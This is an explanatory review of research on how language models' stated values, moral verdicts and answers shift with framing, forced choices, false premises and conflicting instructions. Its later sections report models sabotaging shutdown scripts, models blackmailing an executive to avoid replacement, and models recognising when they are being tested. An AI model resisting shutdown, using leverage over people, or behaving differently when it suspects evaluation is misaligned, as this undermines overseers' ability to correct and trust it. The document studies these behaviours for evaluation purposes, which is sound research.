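Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which value was more important in every pair of the 16 values. The rank correlation between these stated preferences and the preferences inferred from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

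If dᵢ is the number of places that value i moves between the two rankings, the correlation for 16 values without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (16 × (16² − 1)) = 1 − Σdᵢ² / 680

Privacy moved 13 places, which alone lowers the correlation by about 0.25. That move may be reasonable. Chiu and colleagues point out that violating privacy is illegal in many countries, and this might affect a model's choice when it decides what to do with someone's data but not when it compares two abstract nouns.

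Mahajan and colleagues suspected that forced choices accounted for part of the gap. They tested 24 models on the same values and dilemmas with three protocols, some of which allowed the model to answer that the two options were equal or that it depends.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
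| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

By the formula above, a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by almost six places at a correlation of 0.2 and by about three and a half at 0.7. Llama, a large Meta model from 2024, therefore appeared much less inconsistent with its own priorities when it had the option not to state one.

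### What happens to the neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values. Suppose a model compares privacy with creativity ten times, answering "it depends" nine times and "privacy" once. Privacy has then won one comparison out of one, so its win rate is 100%, the same as if the model had chosen privacy all ten times.

Dropping neutral answers to the abstract questions probably kept many arbitrary picks out of the results. Even the most decisive of the 24 models gave neutral answers to 48% of these questions when allowed to. Forced choice would have made it pick between values it did not rank, and those picks would have made its actual priorities harder to identify.

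Dropping neutral answers to the dilemmas can leave too few choices to rank the values. If a model is neutral on 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values. A value might then rank first because the model favored its side in a few unusual dilemmas. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but some of the others still had few choices left. The sharp drop in the correlation is therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated priorities, since many of them may not have a complete ranking to act on.

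Counting each neutral answer as half a win would give privacy a score of 0.55 in the example instead of 1. Mahajan and colleagues counted only decisive answers because widespread ties would undermine the rankings they wanted to correlate. That seems to me a reason to choose a different measure, and they agree that future methods should take neutral answers into account.

They also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow it strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely helped and often lowered the correlation, including for all the Claude models. Liu and colleagues had reported gains of about 23% from similar instructions with three values, but only about 4% with six. A long strict ranking may poorly summarize how these models decide, even if they produced it themselves.

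### When does a forced choice expose a priority?

Forcing a choice makes sense when the situation allows only two outcomes. An AI that must file a report today will either mention the fraud or leave it out, so "it depends" is not an option. The tester learns what the model would do, which is useful to anyone considering it for that job.

Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on whose privacy is at stake and what the lie would be. "It depends" is therefore often the best answer when a model is asked to compare values in the abstract, and a tester who rules it out may create a priority the model didn't already have. If the model's choice in a dilemma later conflicts with that priority, the conflict is weak evidence of inconsistent beliefs.

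Concrete dilemmas can also leave out a good third option. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about the healthcare dilemma, it concluded that it should report the risks accurately and then look for other ways to provide the care. LitmusValues scores this as a loss for care, although Claude was trying to respect both values.

Instructions that force a model to choose can also change the dilemma. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) first compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts. All ten gave tradition higher priority in the conflicts. The researchers then forbade compromise and warned that any delay would cause systemic failure. Under these instructions, tradition lost priority in nine models and security gained priority in all ten. But the new prompt also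 described an emergency, when it is reasonable to care more about security, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the emergency from the effect of forcing a choice.

A tester can check whether a forced choice has created a priority the model doesn't really have by repeating the dilemma with the options in both orders, and again with a neutral option such as "it depends". If the model picks the same action in, say, 19 of 20 forced runs, whichever option comes first, and usually still picks it when the neutral option is available, the priority is real. If the model chooses the neutral option whenever it is available but always leans the same way when forced to choose, it has a weak preference that could still affect what it does in practice. If its forced choices split evenly or follow the order of the options, it probably had no priority.

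By this standard, forced choices are more informative for some models than for others. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in ten of its twelve sets, and DeepSeek's did in nine. But GPT-5.2 followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in six sets, while DeepSeek did so in none.

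## When does the wording of a dilemma change the verdict?

Two people who ask a language model for advice on the same moral problem may describe it differently and get opposite advice. A framing effect is a change of answer caused by a change of wording that leaves the relevant content the same. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of two wrongs, the content clearly stayed the same. With a longer story, it is often debatable whether two versions have the same content, and this affects how much we can learn from a changed verdict.

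### Disputes from Reddit

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on real problems, using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. For each post, the models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information.

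Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed what the researchers call the point of view, and six added a persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

The flip rate is the share of rewritten posts on which a model's verdict differed from its most common verdict in three runs of the original post. The noise floor is the share of original posts that did not get the same verdict in all three runs.

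| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably cause a few flips, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they have little effect beyond chance because the 7.5% flip rate falls within the noise floors of 4% to 13%. GPT-4.1's flip rate for surface edits was almost twice its own noise floor. The noise floors in the table are also too high for a like-for-like comparison, because they measure how often three runs fail to agree, while the flip rate measures how often a single new run departs from the usual verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict in one run out of 30, three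 runs will fail to agree about 10% of the time, but a single new run will differ only about 3% of the time.

Some of those flips may be reasonable. In a dispute about body image, at least three of the four models changed their verdicts when the edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight, which may well have been relevant.

### What a change of narrator tells the reader

A careful human judge might also respond to a change of narrator. A reader can discount "my flatmate was being unreasonable" as one side of a quarrel, but will probably accept "the flatmate was being unreasonable" as a fact of the story if a neutral narrator writes it. A model that trusts the neutral narrator more can reach a different verdict without making a mistake. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their rewrites may subtly change how responsible people seem or how clear those people's intentions are.

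Rewriting can also lose facts. One narrator's ex had given them an old gaming chair and, after they broke up, told them to keep it. In the paper's third-person version, a "partner" gives "the main person" the chair and tells them to keep it, but there is no breakup. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict, although one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 of them and the other in 8.

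The change of narrator may explain only a small part of the 24.3%. The Reddit posts were already in the first person, so one of the two "point-of-view" rewrites kept the same narrator. It removed references to Reddit and ended with "Am I at fault?", and the researchers replaced the forum's answer labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole", with plain ones such as "At_Fault". Verdicts flipped on 21.3% of these posts and 27.3% of those in the third person, so most of the flips could come from the new labels and the missing forum context. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

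Persuasive additions are even harder to treat as mere wording. A sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's behaviour, unlike the remarks about coffee and phone batteries that changed GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. Other people's opinions can also be evidence. When the narrator reported that others blamed them, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points.

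Across all the posts, rewriting them so that narrators justified themselves raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. Gemini then replaced his closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." After that change, three of the four models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". He had said the same thing to his girlfriend in both versions, so his confidence should not have changed the verdict.

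### The same story under different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested different ways of eliciting the verdict while keeping the story the same. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions, slightly shortened, into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model. In the unstructured version, the model received only the post and replied freely, and GPT-4.1-mini then classified the reply.

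On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 11% of Claude's verdicts but 39% of GPT-4.1's, even though GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, pairs of structured protocols agreed on an average of 67.6% of verdicts. Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three alternatives to the standard prompt.

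The researchers conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story, but the comparison is uneven. They chose the protocol sample to contain equal numbers of four verdicts, going by GPT-4.1's verdicts. Blaming only the other party, by far the most stable verdict, made up a quarter of that sample but 55.6% of the verdicts in the full collection. The protocol sample therefore had a larger share of cases that flip easily, so its 22.8% flip rate can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits.

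Still, these flips are harder to excuse than those that followed a rewrite. The model read the same story and answered the same question, so it had no new evidence for a different verdict. GPT-4.1's 39% flip rate is also far above its noise floor.

The unstructured version appeared to change 55% of verdicts, but much of this may be classifier error. The classifier agreed with two human coders on 48% and 56% of a validation set, while the coders agreed with each other on 68%. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. On that question the models became more lenient, with 775 verdicts changing from blaming the narrator to clearing them and 100 changing the other way. This need not be inconsistent, because someone who would find a friend at fault if asked for a ruling may offer support when the friend just tells the story.

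### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, varied the wording by adding or removing the word "not". This is a much smaller change than rewriting a whole story, which can alter many things at once. They tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, with 30 runs for each wording. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to "agree" or "disagree" with a proposal about what he should do, then give its reasoning.

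Elkins and Chun count two answers as endorsing the robbery: agreeing that he should rob the store, and disagreeing that he should not. If P(f) is the share of answers counted as endorsing the action under wording f, the Negation Sensitivity Index is

NSI = max P(f) − min P(f)

where the maximum and minimum run over the wordings being compared. An index of 0 means that the share stayed the same, and 1 means that it went from none to all. The eight commercial models from US companies gave these results for the robbery:

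| Proposal | Answers counted as endorsing the robbery |
|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 40% |
| He should not rob the store | 98% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 44% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 0% |

The upper two proposals differ only in the word "not", and the index for this pair is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. With all four proposals it rises to 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. But the lower two also mention the daughter and add a condition, so those differences might explain a change in the answers. Elkins and Chun treat these compound framings separately when they discuss negation, but their ranking of models uses all four wordings. The scores in that ranking, from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two small models, therefore measure sensitivity to these other changes as well as to "not".

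For the simple pair, the average over all 14 dilemmas looks quite different from the robbery case:

| Group of models | Counted as endorsing under "should" | Counted as endorsing under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The US models moved by only 9 points on average, compared with 58 points in the robbery dilemma, so large shifts in opposite directions must have partly cancelled out. A tester who looked only at the average would miss most of the instability.

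Random variation does not seem to explain the shifts. When the researchers had seven of the models generate text without randomness, the index rose instead of falling.

### Rejecting both statements

A person can consistently disagree with both "he should do it" and "he should not do it", because many actions are neither required nor forbidden. For example, most people think donating a kidney to a stranger is admirable but optional, so they would reject both "you should donate a kidney" and "you should not donate a kidney".

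| The action is | "You should do it" | "You should not do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Required | True | False |
| Forbidden | False | True |
| Optional | False | False |

A person who consistently holds this view about kidneys gets the worst possible score on the index, 1 − 0 = 1, because none of their answers to "you should" count as endorsement and all of their answers to "you should not" do. Elkins and Chun recognise this problem and treat the index as an upper limit on instability.

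They argue that this problem rarely arose in practice. Two people read a sample of 198 responses, including the models' reasoning, and classified the view each one expressed. Only one response treated the action as permissible but not required. Another 12 were uncertain or said it depended, which can also be a coherent reason to reject both statements. These numbers are too small to account for most of the shifts.

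Human coders found a larger problem with the agree/disagree measure. It counted 102 responses as endorsing the action, but the coders judged that 39 of these (38%) did not endorse it and that 25 of the 39 opposed it. A model might "disagree" with the statement that the repairman should not rob the store, then explain why robbery is wrong. The prompt never defined agreement, so such a model may have been disagreeing with the robbery rather than the statement.

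The answer contradicted the reasoning in 32% of the coded responses from small models, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. The small models' jump from 24% to 77% is therefore poor evidence that they came to favour the actions. Elkins and Chun estimate that, across all models, genuine endorsement was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", a much smaller gap. These estimates are rough because the coded sample contained few responses to the plain "should" statements.

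Elkins and Chun suggest that models often react to a word such as "rob" and ignore the "not". One of their examples suggests otherwise. A soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. The paper describes this as ignoring the negation, but the index for the pair is 0, and a model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both statements.

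### A tendency to answer "no"

The small models' averages, converted back into plain answers, show that the models agreed with only about a quarter of the "should" statements and about a quarter of the "should not" statements. A general tendency to disagree would produce the same pattern.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a similar tendency in larger models. They first compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred inaction to action, which psychologists call omission bias, and their preference was stronger than people's. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, all now old.

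A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because "no" usually means doing nothing. A second study with 490 people replicated the omission bias and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show. The phrasing of the question therefore affected these models' decisions even when the physical action was the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the patterns appeared across different models and prompting methods.

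An invented example shows how to separate a bias towards silence from a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a nurse discovers a colleague's mistake, and a model answers "no" 70% of the time to "Should I report it?" and 60% of the time to "Should I keep quiet?" The model favours silence in 70% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second, an average of 55%. It answers "no" 65% of the time overall. Compared with an even split, it leans 5 points towards silence and 15 points towards "no". A tester who asked only the first question would measure a 20-point preference for silence, but 15 of those points would come from the phrasing.

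The omission bias could still be a moral view, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. The tendency to say "no" can't be defended as a moral view unless the model regards the action as optional.

### Values, time and vividness

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, compared framed versions of a dilemma with plain paraphrases, a useful control because any rewording may change a few answers. Their collection has about 24,000 two-option scenarios involving moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicting duties to other people.

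The study used three kinds of framing. One emphasised a value, such as safety or freedom of expression. Another described an option's consequences as coming soon or in the long run. The third made an option more vivid, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The main experiment used Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

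| Framing | Flip rate after framing | Flip rate after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Time | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| Vividness | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid wording changed up to a sixth of decisions, no more than the ordinary paraphrase used as a control. Emphasising a value clearly had a larger effect, adding 15 to 26 points depending on the model.

The reframings may have changed the facts as well as the wording. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A person who has read only the second description has good reason to be more tolerant of the post. The time framing had its largest effect in medical emergencies, where it flipped more than half of each model's decisions, but a doctor deciding whom to treat first needs to know how soon a treatment matters. The framings also targeted the option that the model had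 originally rejected, so the flip rates measure how easily someone can push a model away from its first choice, not how often ordinary wording would do so.

Hwang and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling Llama to judge objectively raised its overall flip rate from 28.6% to 50.7%, about what tossing a coin would produce. Their own method cut the rate to 13.2% by telling the model to rely on its core values and adjusting its internal activity as it read the prompt. But a low flip rate is not always good, because a model that ignored the story and always chose the first option would never flip.

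The paper appeared in 2026 but offers little evidence about new models. Its additional tests included GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 2025. Both were most sensitive to values and least to vividness, and GPT-4o-mini was generally steadier.

### Where wording has the most influence

Close cases seem to be the most sensitive to wording. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped on 8.9% of the rewrites. Verdicts that blamed no one were the least stable, although the paper gives their flip rate as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. A model's verdict is an imperfect sign that a dispute is close, but the written reasoning of three models supports the same conclusion. Their verdicts matched across the three structured protocols only 37.9% of the time when they reconsidered the dispute under all three, compared with 76.2% when they never reconsidered.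 This is fairly good evidence, though it all comes from one forum.

Models also change their verdicts more often on cases where their answers were already unstable, but this doesn't show that wording has more influence there. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured instability with normalised entropy,

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of repeated runs that gave verdict k, out of five possible verdicts. It is 0 if every run agrees and about 0.4 if two thirds of the runs give one verdict and a third give another. For nearly unanimous cases, with an entropy of 0.05, they predicted that 15% to 25% of verdicts would flip after rewording. For an entropy of 0.4, they predicted 35% to 55%.

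However, if a model splits two to one between verdicts, two runs on the same wording will disagree 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 44% of the time. Chance alone could therefore explain the flips in the unstable cases. It could explain only a few percentage points in the nearly unanimous cases, so the effect of wording may be clearer there.

Restricted answer formats can change verdicts, as the relabelled options and the agree/disagree measure show. Allowing a neutral answer can also remove priorities that a forced choice created. It is less clear whether restricted formats make a model more sensitive to the wording of the story. To find out, a tester would have to compare the same rewrites in a restricted and an open format. In the closest evidence available, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the gap between structured and unstructured verdicts was similar across their edits. This suggests that format and wording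 mostly affect verdicts separately.

The evidence on weaker models is mixed. The four small open models that Elkins and Chun tested, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, were all among the five most sensitive when ranked across all four wordings. But they ran these models locally in compressed form, so size may not be the only cause. The commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 was also more sensitive than one of the four. Hwang and colleagues found that Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters flipped less often than the older Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They also report an 86.1% flip rate for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, three times the rate for the version with 8 billion. The 86.1% figure is hard to interpret, because random choices between two options would flip only half the time.

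More reasoning does not reliably make verdicts less sensitive to wording. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 on the Negation Sensitivity Index, compared with 0.47 for the non-reasoning version. But in the Reddit study, extended reasoning raised the share of Claude's verdicts that matched across the three structured protocols from 67.8% to only 69.2%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did only slightly better than its standard one. Framing effects may fade in stronger models, but the newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025.

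## When does a model answer from the scenario instead of from its own beliefs?

A model's answers can stay the same when questions are reworded and still be weak evidence of what it believes. This can happen when the tester asks the model to accept a false premise, gives it conflicting instructions, or builds a scenario that the model recognises as a test.

### If pigs were birds

Suppose a model is told to assume that all pigs are birds and that all birds can fly. If it then says that pigs can fly, but says they can't in a fresh conversation without those premises, it has not contradicted itself. The first answer means that pigs could fly if the premises were true. People reason the same way when they work out what follows from a theory they reject, as Galileo's character Salviati did with Aristotle's. A tester who counts the two answers as a contradiction has mistaken the first for a claim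 about real pigs.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model reasoning from a false premise has to override some of its stored knowledge while still using the rest, which makes such reasoning difficult. For example, to work out which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it were in Rome, a model must set aside what it knows about the tower's location but keep what it knows about Rome's. If it answers "France" instead of "Italy", its knowledge of the real tower has interfered.

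Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) measured this interference in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*. They tested models on CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 logic problems they wrote, and on five existing datasets. Some conclusions were true in the real world and others were false. They told models to judge only whether each conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of whether the premises were true. A model should therefore say that "some cats are dogs" follows from "all cats are dogs".

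Eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 72% accuracy when the problem agreed with what they had learned and 58% when it conflicted, a fall of 14 points. The largest fall was 27 points, on Hierarchical Syllogisms, a dataset of short two-premise arguments. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025), a thesis by one of the same researchers, gives 27 points as the average fall, but the average in the later paper is 14. On CounterLogic itself, the thesis reports 88% and 85%, a gap of 3 points.

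Even the 14-point average is hard to interpret. Four of the six datasets had no labels for which conclusions were believable, so the researchers used the models' own judgements. In the two datasets from the KNOT benchmark, conflicting problems outnumbered the others by about 15 to 1. The two groups of problems may therefore have differed in difficulty as well as in believability.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence. Joishy and colleagues replaced words such as "cat" with random strings such as "nsjf", which made the conclusions meaningless. Models were most accurate when the conclusion was believable, less accurate when it was meaningless and least accurate when it was false. The logic was the same each time, so the models' beliefs about cats and dogs must have affected their answers.

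The models in this study were supposed to answer from the scenario, but their own beliefs influenced their answers. An answer given under a false premise may therefore reflect both. Joishy and colleagues reduced the problem by first asking whether the conclusion was factually correct and then, in a second message, whether it followed from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points. On Hierarchical Syllogisms, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 98.1%. Putting both questions in one message didn't help.

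Asking both questions also shows whether the model keeps the premise separate from its beliefs. A model that answers "pigs can't fly" and then "yes, it follows that they can" has kept them separate. If the odd answer goes away when the tester asks about real pigs, the premise produced it. If the model also answers that real pigs can fly, the tester has found a conflict with its earlier answers.

### False facts as text and as data

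A tester can also put a false answer in the documents a model reads, without asking the model to suppose anything. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictQA, a benchmark that pairs Wikipedia-style passages with "triples", which state a fact in three parts, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). One source supports the correct answer and the other contains false information. The prompt warned the models that the sources might conflict.

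Some questions needed only one of the sources, while others required the model to combine them. The table shows how often GPT-5.1's answers exactly matched the correct ones.

| Type of question | False source | Without the conflict | With the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | Triples | 87% | 32% |
| Either source is enough | Text | 87% | 52% |
| Both sources are needed | Triples | 58% | 34% |
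| Both sources are needed | Text | 83% | 56% |

When either source alone was enough to answer a question, false triples lowered scores more than false text did in all twelve models tested. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on short, explicit facts. But when a question needed both sources, false text lowered scores more in ten of the twelve. Scores in that condition also started higher and could drop further, so it's unclear which format the models relied on more.

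Asking the models to reason step by step also affected their answers. It helped eleven of the twelve models against false triples, but it made some weaker models more likely to accept false text. The models often cited a passage's detail as a reason to trust it. In one case, a false passage placed Nixon's death in Los Angeles while a triple correctly placed it in New York. GPT-4o gave both cities when asked directly, but only Los Angeles after reasoning step by step.

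Giving both cities may be a sensible response to sources that disagree, but exact matching scores it as zero. The researchers' other measure, F1, gives partial credit and would score it 0.67. Some of the drop in the table could therefore come from models that gave both answers instead of believing the false one.

These results don't show where GPT-4o believed Nixon died, because ConflictQA gives the model two conflicting sources. A tester could find out by asking the question first without any documents, then with the false claim as a triple, and then with the same claim as a passage. If the model answers "New York" without documents but "Los Angeles" with either document, the second answer came from the document. If only the passage changes its answer, the format matters as well. In either case, the model might be gullible, but changing its answer wouldn't make it inconsistent.

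### Which instruction wins?

An AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out tasks, may receive conflicting instructions from a company, a user and a file. In *Position, Role or Label*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) studied which instruction the model follows. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions, and no single reply could follow them all. In one, the company's policy specifies camelCase for field names, the user asks for kebab-case, and a saved note specifies snake_case.

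Most research on this question compares whole sources, such as a system prompt and a user's message. But a system prompt usually comes first, arrives in a special type of message and reads like a policy, so if a model ignores it, any of those features could be responsible. Laddha and colleagues kept the text of each instruction the same and separately varied its position, its role (the type of message that carried it) and its label (the words identifying its source).

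The researchers also had to prevent the scenarios from favouring one option. If a scenario about naming fields already contained names in snake_case, a model might copy them regardless of the instructions. They used two automatic checks for wording that gave an option away and for options that could be satisfied together, and they reviewed every batch. In the main comparisons, each option came from each source equally often, so that a model's preference for camelCase could not be mistaken for following the company's instructions.

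The study tested 14 open-weight models, 12 of them both with and without written reasoning, making 26 combinations. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that chose either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. In tasks about using tools and writing files, the models followed a policy placed first in the real system message less often than the same text in a labelled user message. The difference appeared in all 26 combinations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

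A model's answer to a dilemma may depend on how its instructions are arranged rather than on its beliefs. Suppose a scenario tells a model to protect the company's reputation and also to be honest with customers. If the model hides a product fault, the tester may conclude that it puts loyalty above honesty, when it may have followed the instruction that came first. The tester can check this by swapping the two instructions and by putting them in separate messages. If the model's choice changes with the position of the instructions, the choice is a product of the set-up.

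Testers can't rely on a model to point out conflicting instructions. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged. Even when the instructions had just two stated levels of priority, no model followed those priorities in at least 95% of its usable replies. The largest model tested had 122 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may do better.

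### Did models resist being shut down?

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, which led to a dispute about unclear instructions.

Thorstad (2026) summarises the results of shutdown tests on thirteen models in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

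Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, investigated a similar set-up in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They suspected that the models' behavior came from unclear instructions about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more, rather than from an attempt to survive. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions of the set-up and counted how often it immediately took the step that would shut it down.

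| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown ranked above all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the shutdown would also wipe the model and a newer one would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths task | 100% |

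The last version is the most informative because it removes the conflict between the two goals without adding a strongly worded order. A model with the goal of staying on would still have had a reason to resist. Under the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

In the first row, Gemini complied with 7% of shutdowns. The other 93% include sabotage, but often Gemini only tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the files involved. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its rates aren't comparable with these. The clarified prompt ranked the instructions and also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model sometimes did nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from clearing up that misunderstanding.

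In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not completely remove it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and also found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. They accept that a mild preference for self-preservation might remain, but argue that this environment is too sensitive to instructions to measure it. Palisade partly agrees with them, since it also attributes the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task and not to a general wish to survive.

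Several commenters on the post thought this explanation missed the point. One argued that the worry had always been that an AI would see shutdown as an obstacle to whatever goal it had been given. A model that stops resisting under a clear order may still reason that way but care more about obeying. Another noted that the original instruction to allow shutdown was not very ambiguous, and compared it to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it. A third cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement even without an assigned goal.

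I think these objections limit what the reply shows, but the original scenario is still a poor test of self-preservation. The resistance disappeared when the tester ranked the goals or removed the conflict between them, so the set-up caused much of it. Resistance that continued after the task was over, despite a clear order, would have been much better evidence of a wish to survive. The scenario is also weak evidence that a model's actions contradict its stated beliefs, because a model may sincerely say that people should be able to turn it off and still misjudge which of two instructions they want it to put first.

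Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was also influenced by the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This possibility came up in a third of the runs where it did not comply at once. When Gemini was warned in advance, there were fewer failures, but the possibility came up in 89% of them. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player may well assume that the puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

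### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing twelve models records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise naturally. A record scored 0.8 if four out of five answers pointed to a test.

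Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. Li and colleagues also report that Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested nine models on 1,000 records and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

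These scores partly reflect the style of the records. In one comparison, all the models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real conversations written by other models. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. The questions also mattered, since a set chosen for one model could work poorly for another.

Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the exchange as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. The models and scenarios differed, so a tester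 can't assume that a recognition rate from another study applies to their own.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied had different internal activity on test prompts than on ordinary ones, but this doesn't show that the difference affected their replies. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it.

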